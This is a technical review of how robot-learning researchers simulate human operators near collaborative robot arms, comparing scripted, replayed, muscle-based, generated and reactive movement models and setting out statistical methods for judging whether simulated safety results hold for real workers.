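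*SwingBot* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to swing by its arms, varies its simulation within typical ranges. Link masses vary by up to 10% either way, joint friction from 0.3 to 2 times its normal value, and arm motor strength from 0.6 to 1.2 times. Commands arrive up to five control steps late, and observations up to three. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) delays commands by up to 10 milliseconds. For a robot hand, *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) adds errors of up to 5 millimetres to the measured fingertip positions. It also withholds some joint commands at random, because real motors respond late or miss commands. Withholding commands made more difference on the real hand than any other measure the researchers tested.

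Randomisation changes only the parameter values in a physics engine. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that it may not help when the engine's basic assumptions are wrong. If the simulator treats a person's hand as a rigid body, the hand is rigid in every variation, and the policy never trains on soft tissue that gives way.

To check how closely the simulated arm matches the real one, developers can record the real arm's commands and movements, send the same commands to the simulated arm, and compare the two paths. Aljalbout and colleagues define the replay error as

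E = (1/T)·Σ ‖s_sim − s_real‖²,

the average squared difference between the simulated and real states over T steps. This works because an arm that receives the same commands does nearly the same thing each time.

### The gap in human movement

A person's movements can't be replayed from a list of commands, and they depend partly on what the robot does. A simulator could therefore reproduce the arm perfectly and still be wrong about the operator. Aljalbout and colleagues list human behaviour as a separate source of error, noting that simulated people usually follow set patterns with a few basic reactions and that a policy could exploit wrong assumptions about how people behave. *HRIBench* (2026), which presents a set of simulated collaboration tasks, acknowledges that its avatars cannot fully capture the variety and ambiguity of real human behaviour.

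Erickson and colleagues came close to measuring this gap in isolation. They trained two simulated robots, PR2 and Jaco, on four care tasks with simulated people who held still, had average bodies and did not bend at the waist. Eight volunteers in virtual reality headsets then took the place of the simulated people. The robots and the physics remained simulated, so errors in modelling the robots' motors or friction could not explain a change in the results.

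| Average success over four tasks | PR2 | Jaco |
|---|---|---|
| Original policies, simulated people | 46% | 46% |
| Original policies, volunteers | 50% | 16% |
| Revised policies, volunteers | 55% | 37% |

The Jaco arm sometimes moved behind the wheelchair instead of scratching an itch on the volunteer's arm. In pilot tests with lab members, the team had already traced such failures to the simulated bodies. They applied domain randomisation to the person, retraining the policies with varied torso heights and with the waist tilted by up to 10 degrees. The revised policies did better with the volunteers, although neither robot ever completed the washing task. The original and revised policies scored about the same with simulated people, so a simulated test would hardly have revealed the originals' problem.

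This evidence is limited because the robots were meant to touch people and there were only eight volunteers. But the errors were in posture and body size, which are much easier to measure than the ways an operator might reach across a workbench.

### Does exploration have to be simulated?

Eder and colleagues' objection to free exploration applies only when an operator is within reach of the arm. Exploring with a real arm while nobody is near has become practical, usually by fine-tuning a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a large neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It learns mainly from recordings of people operating robots, so its actions are already sensible when reinforcement learning begins.

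Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, improved a VLA in this way on four tasks, including driving a screw and plugging in a network cable. The VLA proposes a short sequence of movements, ã, and a small second network turns it into an edited sequence, a. Training adjusts the second network to minimise

−Q(a) + β·‖a − ã‖²

where Q estimates the reward to come. The second term keeps the edits small, and removing it hurt performance more than any other change the team tried. A supervisor marked each attempt as a success or a failure and could take over the controls. Training took 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, which gave between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data. On a difficult screw-driving task, success rose from 20% to 65%.

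Training on the real arm avoids the simulator's errors in modelling friction, motors and sensors. But none of the four tasks included a person for the arm to avoid. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, discounted over time, so an early success was worth more than a late one. Training therefore favoured speed, and the arms became up to three times as fast in the hardest part of each task. A policy that learns this in an empty cell is not trained to slow down near people, and the force of a collision grows with speed.

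The policy may also react late. Xu and colleagues' policy commits to 0.2 seconds of movement at a time, during which a hand moving at one metre per second travels 20 centimetres. Large models also need time to compute, and the robot's surroundings can change in the meantime. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) includes this delay in training so that the policy learns to act despite it.

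Starting from a pretrained model does not solve the problem of avoiding contact with people either. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slow progress on VLA safety partly to a shortage of recorded failures and near misses involving contact. Staying close to the movements the model proposes prevents wild ones, but if a proposed movement would hit the operator, a slightly edited version may hit her too.

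Some researchers have moved the fine-tuning into a world model, a network trained on robot videos to predict what the camera will show after each action. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), a VLA practises inside such a model, and another network judges from the predicted video whether it succeeded. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) argues that this approach needs fewer real trials than learning on a robot and suffers less from the simulation-to-reality gap than a conventional simulator. The exploration is still simulated, though, and how the simulated people behave depends on the training videos. If these rarely show an arm striking someone, or someone jumping back from an arm, the model has little basis for predicting either.

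#### Dummies and virtual reality

*Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots* (2018) describes a platform on which a person watches a real robot from a distance and controls a dummy that interacts with it, so physical contact doesn't hurt anyone. However, the dummy usually has fewer joints than a person, so it cannot bend and twist like one. The person controlling it may also move it more boldly than she would move her own arm, because she is in no danger.

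Virtual reality lets people move more freely, but it cannot supply enough motion for training. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had 44 people sort crates alongside a virtual robot and rate whether it kept its distance. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes, so they provided at most 11 hours of motion in total, a third of the amount in Thumm and Althoff's training run. Participants gave an average of about nine ratings each when the system asked for them and about five when they chose when to give them. The self-timed ratings, though fewer, better indicated how safe people felt. Coroiu and colleagues also reviewed 20 studies and concluded that human feedback alone cannot train a good policy, and that developers often have to train the policy in simulation first.

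Virtual reality may also change how people behave. *SymBridge* (2025) objects that people in virtual reality cannot interact with the robot directly. Someone who knows the arm cannot hurt her may not pull her hand away as she would from a real one. Erickson and colleagues' policies also assume the person cooperates. Their study suggests a more modest use for virtual reality, finding where simulated people behave differently from real ones.

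#### Learning beside real people

A robot can sometimes learn with a real person instead of in simulation. In *Human-Robot Collaboration via Deep Reinforcement Learning of Real-World Interactions* (2019), a robot and a human partner learned a shared physical task from scratch in 30 minutes and then did about as well as two people. Learning this way is acceptable only where the robot's mistakes cannot injure its partner, and a powerful arm learning to avoid people does not meet that condition.

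*i-Sim2Real* (2022) uses both simulation and play with real people to train a table tennis robot. The researchers built a rough model of human play from recordings and trained the robot against it in simulation. The robot then played with real people, and the researchers used data from their shots to improve the model and continued training with it. Repeating this cycle is useful because people can show how they respond to the robot only once it can play. In table tennis, the table keeps the person and the robot apart, so real sessions with a cobot would need another form of protection.

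A safety layer that stops the arm or replaces dangerous actions might provide that protection. With one in place, Thumm and Althoff's arm had no dangerous collisions during training, although they too trained it in simulation. A safety layer also changes what the learner can find out. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a policy trained only with a safety filter steered well among obstacles when the filter was on and much worse when it was off. An arm training beside a real person would likewise learn little about what happens in situations the layer prevents, such as how the person reacts when the arm passes close by at speed.

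AIhub describes a method that builds the constraints into the available actions, so that the learner can choose only safe ones. The method works best for things the robot controls, such as its joint angles or its distance from a fixed table. Several moving agents can still trap the robot together, even if it can avoid each of them individually.

Any such layer also has to work correctly from the first random action. Thumm and Althoff's layer assumes that no human joint moves faster than two metres per second. If that figure is too low, nobody gets hurt in a simulator, but a real operator might be injured before anyone notices the error.

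## How simulated people are made to move

Thumm and Althoff's safety layer uses a limit on how fast people can move, but training requires a human movement model, which sets the position of the person's head, arms and hands at every simulation step. Researchers use several kinds of model.

| Model | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost | Movements it cannot produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Poses, paths or rules that an engineer writes | A few movements with random variation | Very little | Any that the engineer did not think of |
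| Replayed recording | Recordings of people doing the task | The same movements, slightly shifted | A tracking laboratory and volunteers | Any response to the robot |
| Muscle model | Body measurements, muscle strengths, a signal for each muscle | Movements and forces a body could produce | Clinical data, slower simulation | Purposeful ones, unless something else supplies the signals |
| Learned generator | A library of recordings, often a written prompt | New movements that resemble the library | Data, and weeding out faulty results | Those unlike anything in the library |
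| Reactive person | Rules, a reward, or recordings of people interacting | Movements that depend on the robot | A second learner, or interaction data | Reactions that the rules, reward or data do not lead to |
| Real person in virtual reality | A volunteer with a headset | Real reactions to a virtual robot | People's time | Those the equipment does not track |

### People who hold still or follow a script

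In the simplest model, the person tries to hold one pose. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) used this model to train four commercial robots on six care tasks, such as feeding and dressing. The simulated bodies are of average size and have 40 joints. Each person has one of three impairments: a tremor that swings the head or arm by up to 20 degrees to either side, weakness that can cut joint strength to a quarter, or stiffness that can halve the range of motion. A neural network trained on motion capture (recordings of people's movements) rules out arm poses that human joints could not reach.

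A simulated person who holds still can be enough for training if the policy reacts only to the person's current pose. Erickson and colleagues gave this reason for not modelling realistic movement in their later virtual reality study. Their policies kept no memory of earlier observations, so how a person moved over time could not affect them. The argument fails for a robot that has to avoid contact. If the policy observes only positions, it cannot distinguish a hand passing through a point at one metre per second from a hand resting there. By the next action, a tenth of a second later, the moving hand is 10 centimetres away.

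Scripts are an easy way to add movement. Elguea-Aguinaco and colleagues made the worker's hand jitter in place, and Liu and colleagues moved the person's arms around a centre that changed each episode. But a scripted operator bends down for a dropped part only if somebody has written that into the script.

### Muscles and soft tissue

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *RCareWorld*, built more detailed bodies for care robots. They modelled six people with different disabilities from published clinical data on body size, weight, joint range and muscle strength. Each muscle contracts with a force

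F = a · F_max · f_L · f_V,

where a is how strongly the muscle is activated, F_max is its maximum force, and f_L and f_V adjust for its current length and speed of contraction. The simulator adds the elasticity of the tissue and converts the result into a turning force on the joint. A second version of the body leaves out the muscles and has soft tissue that deforms when a robot presses on it, which a rigid simulated hand cannot do.

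Muscles added little computing time. When the researchers moved the neck of one simulated person in an empty scene, a plain skeleton ran at 507 frames per second, a skeleton with muscles at 447, and a skeleton with soft tissue at 87.

A muscle model calculates the movement that a given pattern of activation produces, but something else has to choose the pattern. The model can show whether an operator is able to reach the welder, but not whether she will. In RCareWorld, a planner, a learned policy or a behaviour tree (a script with branches) makes such choices. In its care tasks, the person mostly sits or lies still while the robot works. Ye and colleagues tried their washing policy on one real person with a build similar to the simulated patient's, and it succeeded in four of five trials.

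### Replaying recorded movements

In replay, the simulated person repeats movements recorded from a real one. *HandoverSim* (Chao, Paxton and colleagues, 2022) uses recordings of ten people who each picked up 20 objects, five times per object, and held them out to an imagined partner across a table. That gave 1,000 clips of just under three seconds, or less than 50 minutes of movement. In the simulator, a robot arm has to take the object without touching the hand.

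When a clip ends, the hand stays in its last position. It releases the object once both gripper fingers have touched the object for a tenth of a second. Chao and colleagues call the assumption that the giver ignores the robot "rather naive", but point out that people sometimes hand things over without looking because they are busy with something else.

A still hand is easier for a robot to work with than a moving one. A policy that had learned to grasp stationary objects touched the hand in 5% of the standard test scenes when it waited for the hand to stop, and in 9% when it did not.

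Four years later, Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues (2026), in *R2HandoverSim*, still used a motionless hand for the reverse task, in which the robot gives the object to the person. They explain that a receiver's adaptive behaviour is difficult to model. They compared four handover methods in simulation and then in 600 trials with 30 people. The same method did best in both, succeeding in 67.9% of trials in simulation and 73.3% with people. The second-best method in simulation came last with people, its success rate falling from 66.2% to 56.7%, which the researchers attribute to sensor noise and calibration errors. The other three methods all did better with people than in simulation, perhaps partly because a real receiver can move her hand to meet the object.

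### Human-Robot Gym

*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023; final version 2024) replays recorded whole-body human movements in eight industrial tasks. Its developers object that people in Assistive Gym and RCareWorld hardly move, and that the hand in HandoverSim stops once it has presented the object. They recorded people performing each task with the relevant objects in the scene. They made 15 recordings of receiving an object from the robot, 12 each of reaching and of picking and placing, 11 each of hammering and of handing the robot an object, 9 of lifting something with the robot, and 8 each of inspecting an object and of stacking. Each episode uses a random recording and slightly changes where the person starts and which way they face.

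Training is fast, at about 18 seconds per 1,000 actions on ten processor cores. The learners mastered reaching and pick-and-place tasks, but none of the methods solved stacking or taking an object from a person. The developers attribute the difficulty mainly to complex manipulation and human movement.

#### Waiting for the robot

A recording has a fixed length, but nobody knows in advance how long the robot will take. If the recorded person waits two seconds with an object in her hand and the robot needs five, she will carry on as if it had already taken the object. Freezing her looks unnatural, and looping the two seconds makes her jump each time the loop restarts. Human-Robot Gym instead changes which moment of the recording it shows. If t is the time since the episode began, it shows the moment τ, where

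τ = t, before the wait begins and after the robot has acted

τ = t_I + A₁·sin(ω₁·(t − t_I)) + A₂·sin(ω₂·(t − t_I)) + …, during the wait

Here t_I is the time when the wait begins. The amplitudes A set how far the recording moves away from that moment, and the frequencies ω set how quickly. Both vary randomly from episode to episode.

Suppose the wait begins at 3 seconds and uses a single sine with an amplitude of 0.5 seconds and a frequency of 2 radians per second. At 3.5 seconds the simulator shows the recording at 3.42 seconds, so the movement has slowed down. At 3.79 seconds the recording reaches 3.5 seconds and stops for an instant. It then runs backwards, passing 3.0 seconds at 4.57 seconds and stopping at 2.5 seconds at 5.36 seconds, before running forwards again. The person sways through the same one-second stretch of movement until the robot has done its part. With several sines the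 swaying is less regular.

Suppose the robot takes the object at 5 seconds, when the simulator is showing the 2.62-second point of the recording. Taken literally, the formula would make the recording jump to 5.0 seconds. But the paper describes the recording as moving on to the next movement, so the software presumably allows for the time spent waiting.

The formula changes only the timing. Every pose during the wait comes from the recording, so however long the robot takes, the simulated person never puts the object down, shifts her grip or leans over to see why the arm is delayed.

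#### Testing for overfitting

With so few recordings, a policy might memorise them instead of learning to work with people. It could recognise a clip from its opening moments and predict where the hands will be for the rest of the episode. This is a form of overfitting, in which a learner does well on its training examples and badly on new ones.

The developers tested for overfitting with the lifting task, which depends heavily on how the person moves. They trained policies on seven of the nine recordings and tested them on the other two. They did this for five different divisions of the recordings, training five policies for each, 25 in all. Average reward and success were only slightly lower on the unseen recordings, and the reward was within the 95% confidence interval for the training recordings. They conclude that overfitting is not a significant problem.

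This is good evidence that the policies had not memorised seven clips, but weaker evidence of how they would perform with other operators. The unseen recordings show the same task, captured for the same purpose with the same equipment. The paper gives the number of recordings but not the number of people in them, so the test may not have included anyone new.

Rare movements are also likely to be missing from both halves of the data. If an operator drops a part once in 200 cycles (an invented figure), the chance that nine recorded cycles include a dropped part is about 4%. A policy could score equally well on all nine recordings without ever encountering an operator who bends down to pick up a part.

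The test also does not show that the policies avoid people by themselves, because a safety layer ran in all the experiments and would stop the arm before a collision. If a policy responded wrongly to an unfamiliar movement, the arm might lose time but would not hit anyone.

### What a recording leaves out

Recorded human motion does not respond to the robot being trained. If the welding arm swings across the workbench while a replayed operator is reaching for a part, her hand continues into the arm. A real operator might snatch her hand back, or duck the wrong way. Human-Robot Gym shifts recordings sideways, which changes where the operator reaches but does not make her react to the arm.

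Training is stricter than reality in one respect, because the replayed operator never moves out of the robot's way. The policy therefore cannot learn motions that avoid contact only if the person steps back.

But real people also do risky things because of the robot. An operator may lean in to check why the arm has paused, or reach underneath it to save a few seconds. She may also form new habits over time. If the arm always slows down before it reaches the welder, she may learn after a few weeks that she has just enough time to grab the next part. Recordings made before the policy existed can't include habits that people form in response to it.

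### Who has been recorded

Researchers have begun to record industrial work on a larger scale, mostly to teach software to recognise what a worker is doing. Bello, Ray and colleagues (2026) recorded 36 people for *OpenMarcie*. Twelve assembled and dismantled a bicycle without a fixed procedure, and 24 assembled a 3D printer from the manufacturer's instructions, sometimes checking and correcting each other's work. Bello and colleagues believe *OpenMarcie* is the largest dataset of its kind for manufacturing.

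*Kaiwu* (2025) contains recordings of 20 people, with an average age of 24, who each spent two hours assembling a robot arm. Because they were building the arm, the recordings do not show how people behave beside a working one. *A Multimodal Dataset for Enhancing Industrial Task Monitoring and Engagement Prediction* (2025) combines video, motion-sensor data and body poses from assembly and disassembly. Its long, uncut sequences are more likely than short clips to include pauses and mistakes.

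How researchers divide such data affects what a test can establish. In *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), five people practised with the system and then picked up each type of component ten times. The researchers trained the system on a random 80% of each person's data and tested it on the rest, so everyone in the test data was also in the training data. HandoverSim offers a stricter division, with seven people for training, one for tuning and two for testing.

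### Generated movements

A movement generator is a neural network that learns from a large library of recordings and produces new movements, often from a written description. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) proposes generating hand movements to give handover policies more variety than recordings can. *PACT* (2026) instead varies what people want to do. It has ten simulated people in a home, each with an invented personality that influences their plans for the day, but their body movements come from existing motion libraries.

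*HRIBench* generates simulated people who give the robot instructions, work with it, or get in its way. The software turns written prompts into body movements, then adjusts the hands, torso and direction of approach to suit the task. Of 2,000 generated interactions, 786 passed automatic checks and inspection by the developers. The checks removed physically impossible scenes, such as those with a body deep inside an object. They also removed scenes where the person's hand missed its target, so the simulated people are less clumsy than real ones.

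Training on generated interactions with people helped a real robot arm. A pretrained robot model succeeded in 3 of 30 trials after training on 20 real demonstrations per task, and in 13 of 30 when it was first trained on the generated interactions. In the task where a person interfered, successes rose from 0 to 4 out of 10. However, the simulated intruders are only partly realistic, because their movements follow a schedule fixed before the robot starts, so they interrupt the robot but don't react to it.

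A network can also predict what a real partner is doing. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) trains humanoid robots from recordings of two people interacting. At close range the partner's body is often partly hidden from the robot's camera, so the policy also learns to predict the partner's pose. The recordings show people responding to other people, and they may respond differently to a robot.

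### People who react to the robot

A reactive model calculates the person's next movement from what the robot has just done. The simplest version is a rule, such as stepping back when the arm comes within 30 centimetres. Learned versions are harder to build. *SymBridge* notes that some earlier models of interactive movement need one partner's entire movement before they can generate the other's. Such models can't be used during training, because the robot chooses its actions one at a time, each depending on what the person has just done.

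Assistive Gym addresses the lack of data by training the simulated person too. The robot and the person have separate policies, which train at the same time on the same reward. The person is just strong enough to lift her head and arm. For each task, the table gives the best robot's success rate with a person who holds still and with one who has learned to help.

| Task | Holds still | Learned to help |
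|---|---|---|
| Scratching an itch | 54% | 68% |
| Washing | 24% | 81% |
| Feeding | 88% | 99% |
| Drinking | 72% | 79% |
| Dressing | 26% | 89% |

Success rose by 30 percentage points on average. Part of the gain comes from the person, who might turn her arm over so the robot can reach the itch. The researchers tested each robot with the partner it had trained with, so the figures do not measure how well it would work with a new partner.

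A shared reward suits care tasks because the patient usually wants the robot to succeed, but it suits the welding cell less well. If the shared reward penalised contact, the simulated operator would learn to dodge, and the arm could come to rely partly on her moving away. She would also never act tired, distracted or hurried unless doing so happened to earn reward.

### Real people in virtual reality

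When a volunteer in a headset supplies the movement, nobody has to write rules for how the simulated person reacts. To see a wide range of movements, Erickson and colleagues told their eight volunteers what to accomplish but not how. Each volunteer completed 16 trials of 20 seconds, so the whole study produced about 43 minutes of movement.

The simulator still had to estimate part of the upper body's movement from the position and orientation of the headset and of a controller in each hand. Each controller supplies six numbers, but the simulated arm has seven joints, so several elbow positions can fit the same hand position and orientation, and the software has to choose one. The researchers found the errors minor for care tasks. With a cobot, the elbow may be the part of the operator closest to the robot arm, and an error of a few centimetres there could make the simulator miss a contact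 or record a false one.

The researchers then compared the volunteers with the simulated people. The original fixed torso heights differed significantly from the volunteers' heights, while the revised, randomised heights did not. With only eight volunteers, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the heights match. All eight were able-bodied and between 19 and 24 years old.

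## When a human movement model is sound enough to rely on

A human movement model is sound if the safety conclusions engineers draw with it hold for the real people in the stated workplace. A model can be sound for one conclusion and not for another. An engineer who wants to know how often the welding arm will touch the operator needs a different model from one who wants to know whether the arm can always stop before she reaches it. The University of York's *2.7 Using simulation*, a guide for cobot developers, similarly says that simulations in general have to be complete and representative for the question at hand.

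### Representative and over-approximating models

Estimating a contact rate requires a representative model, which produces each kind of movement about as often as real people do. If real operators reach across the arm's path in one cycle out of fifty, the simulated operators should too. Guaranteeing no contact requires an over-approximating model, which contains every movement real people could make, however unlikely. It may also contain movements nobody could make, which slow the robot unnecessarily but do not put anyone at risk.

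A simple over-approximating model surrounds each of the operator's joints with a sphere that grows at the highest speed the designers consider possible. At two metres per second, the sphere around her hand has a radius of one metre after half a second. The model doesn't show where in the sphere the hand is likely to be, so it can't be used to estimate a contact rate. A representative model can, but it might reproduce ordinary reaching very accurately and never produce a fall. If falls are rare enough, the estimated contact rate is still nearly right. However, a guarantee based on the model is false as soon as an operator falls into the arm's path.

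Looking realistic does not show that a model has either property. Replayed recordings of people look real, but nine clips of successful lifts contain no dropped parts. The growing spheres look nothing like a person, yet they enclose every movement that stays below the speed limit. Someone watching a simulation can judge whether each movement looks natural, but not how often it should occur or which movements are missing. Making a model look more natural can even make it less representative, as when *HRIBench* filtered out clumsy movements.

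### What clean simulated episodes leave open

Let e be the share of real episodes that include a movement the simulator cannot produce. These episodes are uncovered, and the rest are covered. The real contact rate is then

p_real = (1 − e)·p_covered + e·p_uncovered,

where p_covered and p_uncovered are the contact rates in the two kinds of episode.

Suppose the policy completes a million simulated episodes without a contact. If the simulator is representative of the covered episodes, p_covered is below 3 in a million with 95% confidence. (By a common rule of thumb, no events in n independent trials puts the true rate below about 3/n.) Suppose also that e is 0.001 and that the arm touches someone in 10% of uncovered episodes. The uncovered episodes then contribute

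0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or one contact in 10,000 episodes, more than thirty times as much as the covered ones. A cell that runs 500 cycles a shift would have a contact about every 20 shifts. A billion clean episodes in the simulator would not change this figure.

Simulated tests cannot estimate e or p_uncovered, because they include only movements that the simulator can produce. The 10% figure for p_uncovered may be too low, since the policy has never trained on movements that the simulator cannot produce.

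An engineer can reduce e by adding a missing movement once she has thought of it. The York guide suggests simulating an oily part that slips from the gripper by having the gripper release it at random, without modelling the detailed physics. A simulated operator could also bend down at random, so that the policy is trained and tested on bending. However, an invented frequency does not make the model representative, and e still includes every movement that nobody has thought of.

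Observing real work puts an upper limit on e. If an engineer checks 3,000 real episodes and the simulator could have produced all of them, e is below 0.001 with 95% confidence. At 30 seconds per cycle, that takes 25 hours. For uncovered episodes to contribute less than one contact per million episodes, with p_uncovered still at 10%, e must be below 0.00001. Showing that takes 300,000 episodes, or 2,500 hours. The nine lifting recordings in *Human-Robot Gym* would have shown only that e was below 28%, even if all nine had been new recordings used to test a finished model. These calculations assume that episodes are independent, and 3,000 cycles by the same operator are not.

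The formula also applies to guarantees. If the model over-approximates human movement and the rest of the safety system works, p_covered is zero. The remaining risk is e·p_uncovered, where e is now the share of episodes in which someone moves outside the predicted set.

### How models fall short

#### Rare movements and unrepresented people

If an operator drops a part once in 200 cycles and the simulated operator never does, e is at least 0.005. Other gaps are harder to quantify. *Reachset Conformance Testing of Human Arms with a Biomechanical Model* (Stark, Pereira and Althoff, 2018) lists reflexes, tripping and grabbing at falling objects as movements that may be missing from the data behind statistical predictions.

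Whether a group of volunteers is suitable depends on the kind of model. Pereira and Althoff (2017), in *Overapproximative Human Arm Occupancy Prediction for Collision Avoidance*, built an over-approximating model of the arm from recordings of 38 people aged 18 to 49, with a median age of 24. Half of them did at least three hours of sport a week. Young, athletic people are a reasonable choice for finding out how fast an arm can move, but they would not suit a representative model of a factory where many operators are over 50, because older workers may move more slowly, pause more often or steady themselves on the bench.

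#### Several people at once

Over-approximating models extend easily to several people. The controller checks the robot's path against the predicted volume for each person, so in Pereira and Althoff's method the computing time grows in proportion to the number of people. The sensors still have to detect everyone, including an operator standing behind a colleague. A representative model is harder to extend, because people respond to each other. Two operators may pass a part across the arm's path, or one may step back to make room for the other and end up closer to the robot. Two copies of a one-person model would not produce either movement at a realistic rate.

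#### Policies that exploit the model

Training can magnify a small error in a human movement model. In *Human-Robot Gym*, for example, a policy could learn how far the waiting person's hand sways and send the robot's arm just past that point, even though a real operator's hand could move farther.

So e and p_uncovered depend on the policy as well as on the people. A human movement model that is good enough for testing a hand-programmed path may still be unsound for a policy that has adapted to it over millions of training steps. Testing the policy with the model it trained on will not reveal the problem, but a separately built model might, unless both models share the flaw.

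### Startle near a moving arm

People also move because of the robot, sometimes involuntarily. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) studied how often an approaching arm startles or surprises someone. Twenty-nine volunteers took turns sitting at a table and answering a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm traced squares 44 centimetres away. After a random number of squares, the arm moved towards the volunteer and stopped 0 to 25 centimetres from the tablet. It approached at 0.25 metres per second in one set of trials and at 0.55 to 1 metre per second in another. Two people independently marked signs of startle or surprise in videos of the trials, such as jerking shoulders, evasive movements, freezing and rapid blinking, and their ratings agreed closely.

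The arm's first approach produced far more of these signs than later ones. Kirschner and colleagues concluded that the volunteers had not expected it, and excluded it when calculating how often people reacted at each distance and speed. The resulting rates therefore apply to people who know that the arm may come towards them, and probably understate how often a new employee would react in her first minute at the cell.

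The researchers then used these rates to set a speed limit that falls as the arm gets closer, aiming to keep reactions to 15% of approaches. They tested the limit with 11 volunteers.

| Distance from tablet | Robot speed | Reactions, first rater | Reactions, second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.405 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 20 cm | 0.33 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 15 cm | 0.255 m/s | 0% | 5% |
| 10 cm | 0.18 m/s | 13% | 13% |
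| 5 cm | 0.105 m/s | 19% | 14% |
| 0 cm | 0.03 m/s | 25% | 50% |

Kirschner and colleagues report success at five of the six distances, although the first rater's figure for 5 centimetres also exceeds the target. At the closest distance, the arm came within about 4 centimetres of the volunteers' fingertips and caused reactions in at least a quarter of approaches, even though it moved at only 3 centimetres per second. The sample is so small that a single reaction changes a rate by about five percentage points.

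Even so, the rates are far too high for a movement model to leave startle out. If people react to one close approach in eight, and a simulator contains no reactions, e is more than a hundred times the 0.001 assumed above. It is unclear how many of these reactions would be dangerous, because the signs included raised eyebrows and smiles of relief, and the researchers did not measure how far or how fast anyone's hands moved. A modeller could use the study to decide how often a simulated operator should be startled, but not how she should react.

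The drop after the first approach also shows that people adapt to a robot within minutes. Over weeks, adaptation could make the work safer or more dangerous. An operator who no longer flinches may also have stopped watching the arm. A single-session experiment cannot show which effect is stronger.

### Testing with new people and workplaces

The most direct test of a model is to check it against recordings of people whose movements were not used to build it. The number of people matters more than the number of movements, because a thousand movements by one person still reflect one person's habits. If a model works for both of the people that HandoverSim reserves for testing, it could still fail for up to 78% of people, at 95% confidence. If it works for all 30 people in a larger test, the figure falls to about 10%, provided they are a random sample of the future operators, which university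 volunteers in their early twenties are not.

Workplaces need the same treatment, because a higher bench changes how people reach and a faster line changes how often they hurry. If a model built in one factory also works in a second, that is some evidence that it does not depend on the first factory's layout, but little evidence that it will work in a third where the operators work in pairs.

#### Comparing distributions

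Engineers can also measure the statistical distance between recorded and simulated movement. One such measure, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities of any given set of movements in the recordings and in the simulator. If this distance is δ for whole episodes, and the simulated robot is accurate, a policy's real and simulated contact rates differ by at most δ, because the episodes that end in contact are one such set. The distance is at least e, because uncovered movements have probability e in reality and zero in the simulator.

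A small enough δ would therefore justify relying on the simulator's contact rate. But nobody can compare every possible set of movements, so engineers compare summaries, such as the top speed of the hand in each episode. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between real and simulated episodes is the largest gap between their cumulative curves, which give the share of episodes below each speed. If the simulator lacks a fast movement that occurs in one real episode in 1,000 and is otherwise perfect, the gap is 0.001. With n recorded episodes, chance alone often produces gaps of up to about 1.36/√n, so a gap of 0.001 would stand out only after about 1.8 million recordings.

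A close statistical match between simulated and recorded movements is good evidence that the model reproduces ordinary movements, but almost no evidence that it reproduces rare ones. Searching the recordings for movements that the simulator cannot produce is a much more efficient way to check the rare ones. If a movement occurs in one episode in 1,000, a set of 3,000 recorded episodes has a 95% chance of containing at least one example.

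### Conformance tests

The natural way to test an over-approximating model is to record real movements and check whether any of them leaves the predicted set. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) strictly defines conformance, the property being tested. A model conforms to a real system if, in every possible test case and at every time step, the set of outputs the model can reach contains the set the real system can reach. Safety properties then transfer from the model to the real system. But the real set is unknown, so testers can check conformance only for a finite number of measurements and cannot prove it in general.

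Pereira and Althoff tested their arm model in this way. To build the model, they recorded the 38 volunteers punching forwards and swinging their arms between set positions as fast as possible. They used the recordings to set limits on the joints' position, speed and acceleration. The model uses the arm's measured position and speed to compute a volume that should contain everywhere the arm could be up to a chosen time.

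Pereira and Althoff then tested the model on 289 recordings from a public database at Carnegie Mellon University. For every time step, they checked whether the markers on the arm were inside the predicted volume 17, 33 and 50 milliseconds later. The volume contained all 96 everyday movements, which included construction work, machining and stumbling. A few of the sports, dance and acrobatic movements left the volume because they were faster than anything the volunteers had done. When Pereira and Althoff halved the ranges of speed and acceleration, some everyday movements also left the volume, so the test could detect limits that were much too narrow.

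This is good evidence for the model, but even if the database is typical of factory work, the model could still fail for up to 3% of everyday movements after 96 successes. The recordings were also not entirely new to the researchers, who had used them to test an earlier version of the model in *Overapproximative Arm Occupancy Prediction for Human-Robot Co-existence Built from Archetypal Movements*. The volunteers' elbows accelerated less than those in an earlier study by Amis and colleagues, reaching maxima of 524 and 676 radians per second squared in the two directions, compared with average maxima of 800 and 780. Pereira and Althoff consider these values to be in good agreement, but a model that has to contain every possible movement has to use the higher ones.

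The model also leaves out movements of the spine and shoulder joint complex, which Pereira and Althoff say it should account for. An operator can hardly lean forward in 50 milliseconds. But if a robot needs half a second to stop, the prediction has to cover that half second, during which leaning can move her whole arm closer.

A simpler prediction based on ISO standards missed some movements in all four categories, including the everyday one. This matters because safety layers often take their assumed human speed from such standards. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example limit of 1.6 metres per second for each body part.

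#### Searching for extreme movements

A test on recordings cannot reveal a movement that nobody recorded. Stark and colleagues therefore searched for extreme movements with a detailed simulation of the arm's bones and 50 muscles. Switching each muscle fully on or off gives about 10¹⁵ combinations, too many to try. They grouped muscles with similar effects into 10 groups, which left 1,024 combinations, and simulated each one for up to 50 milliseconds. They then searched randomly for further movements in which the muscles switched on or off partway through.

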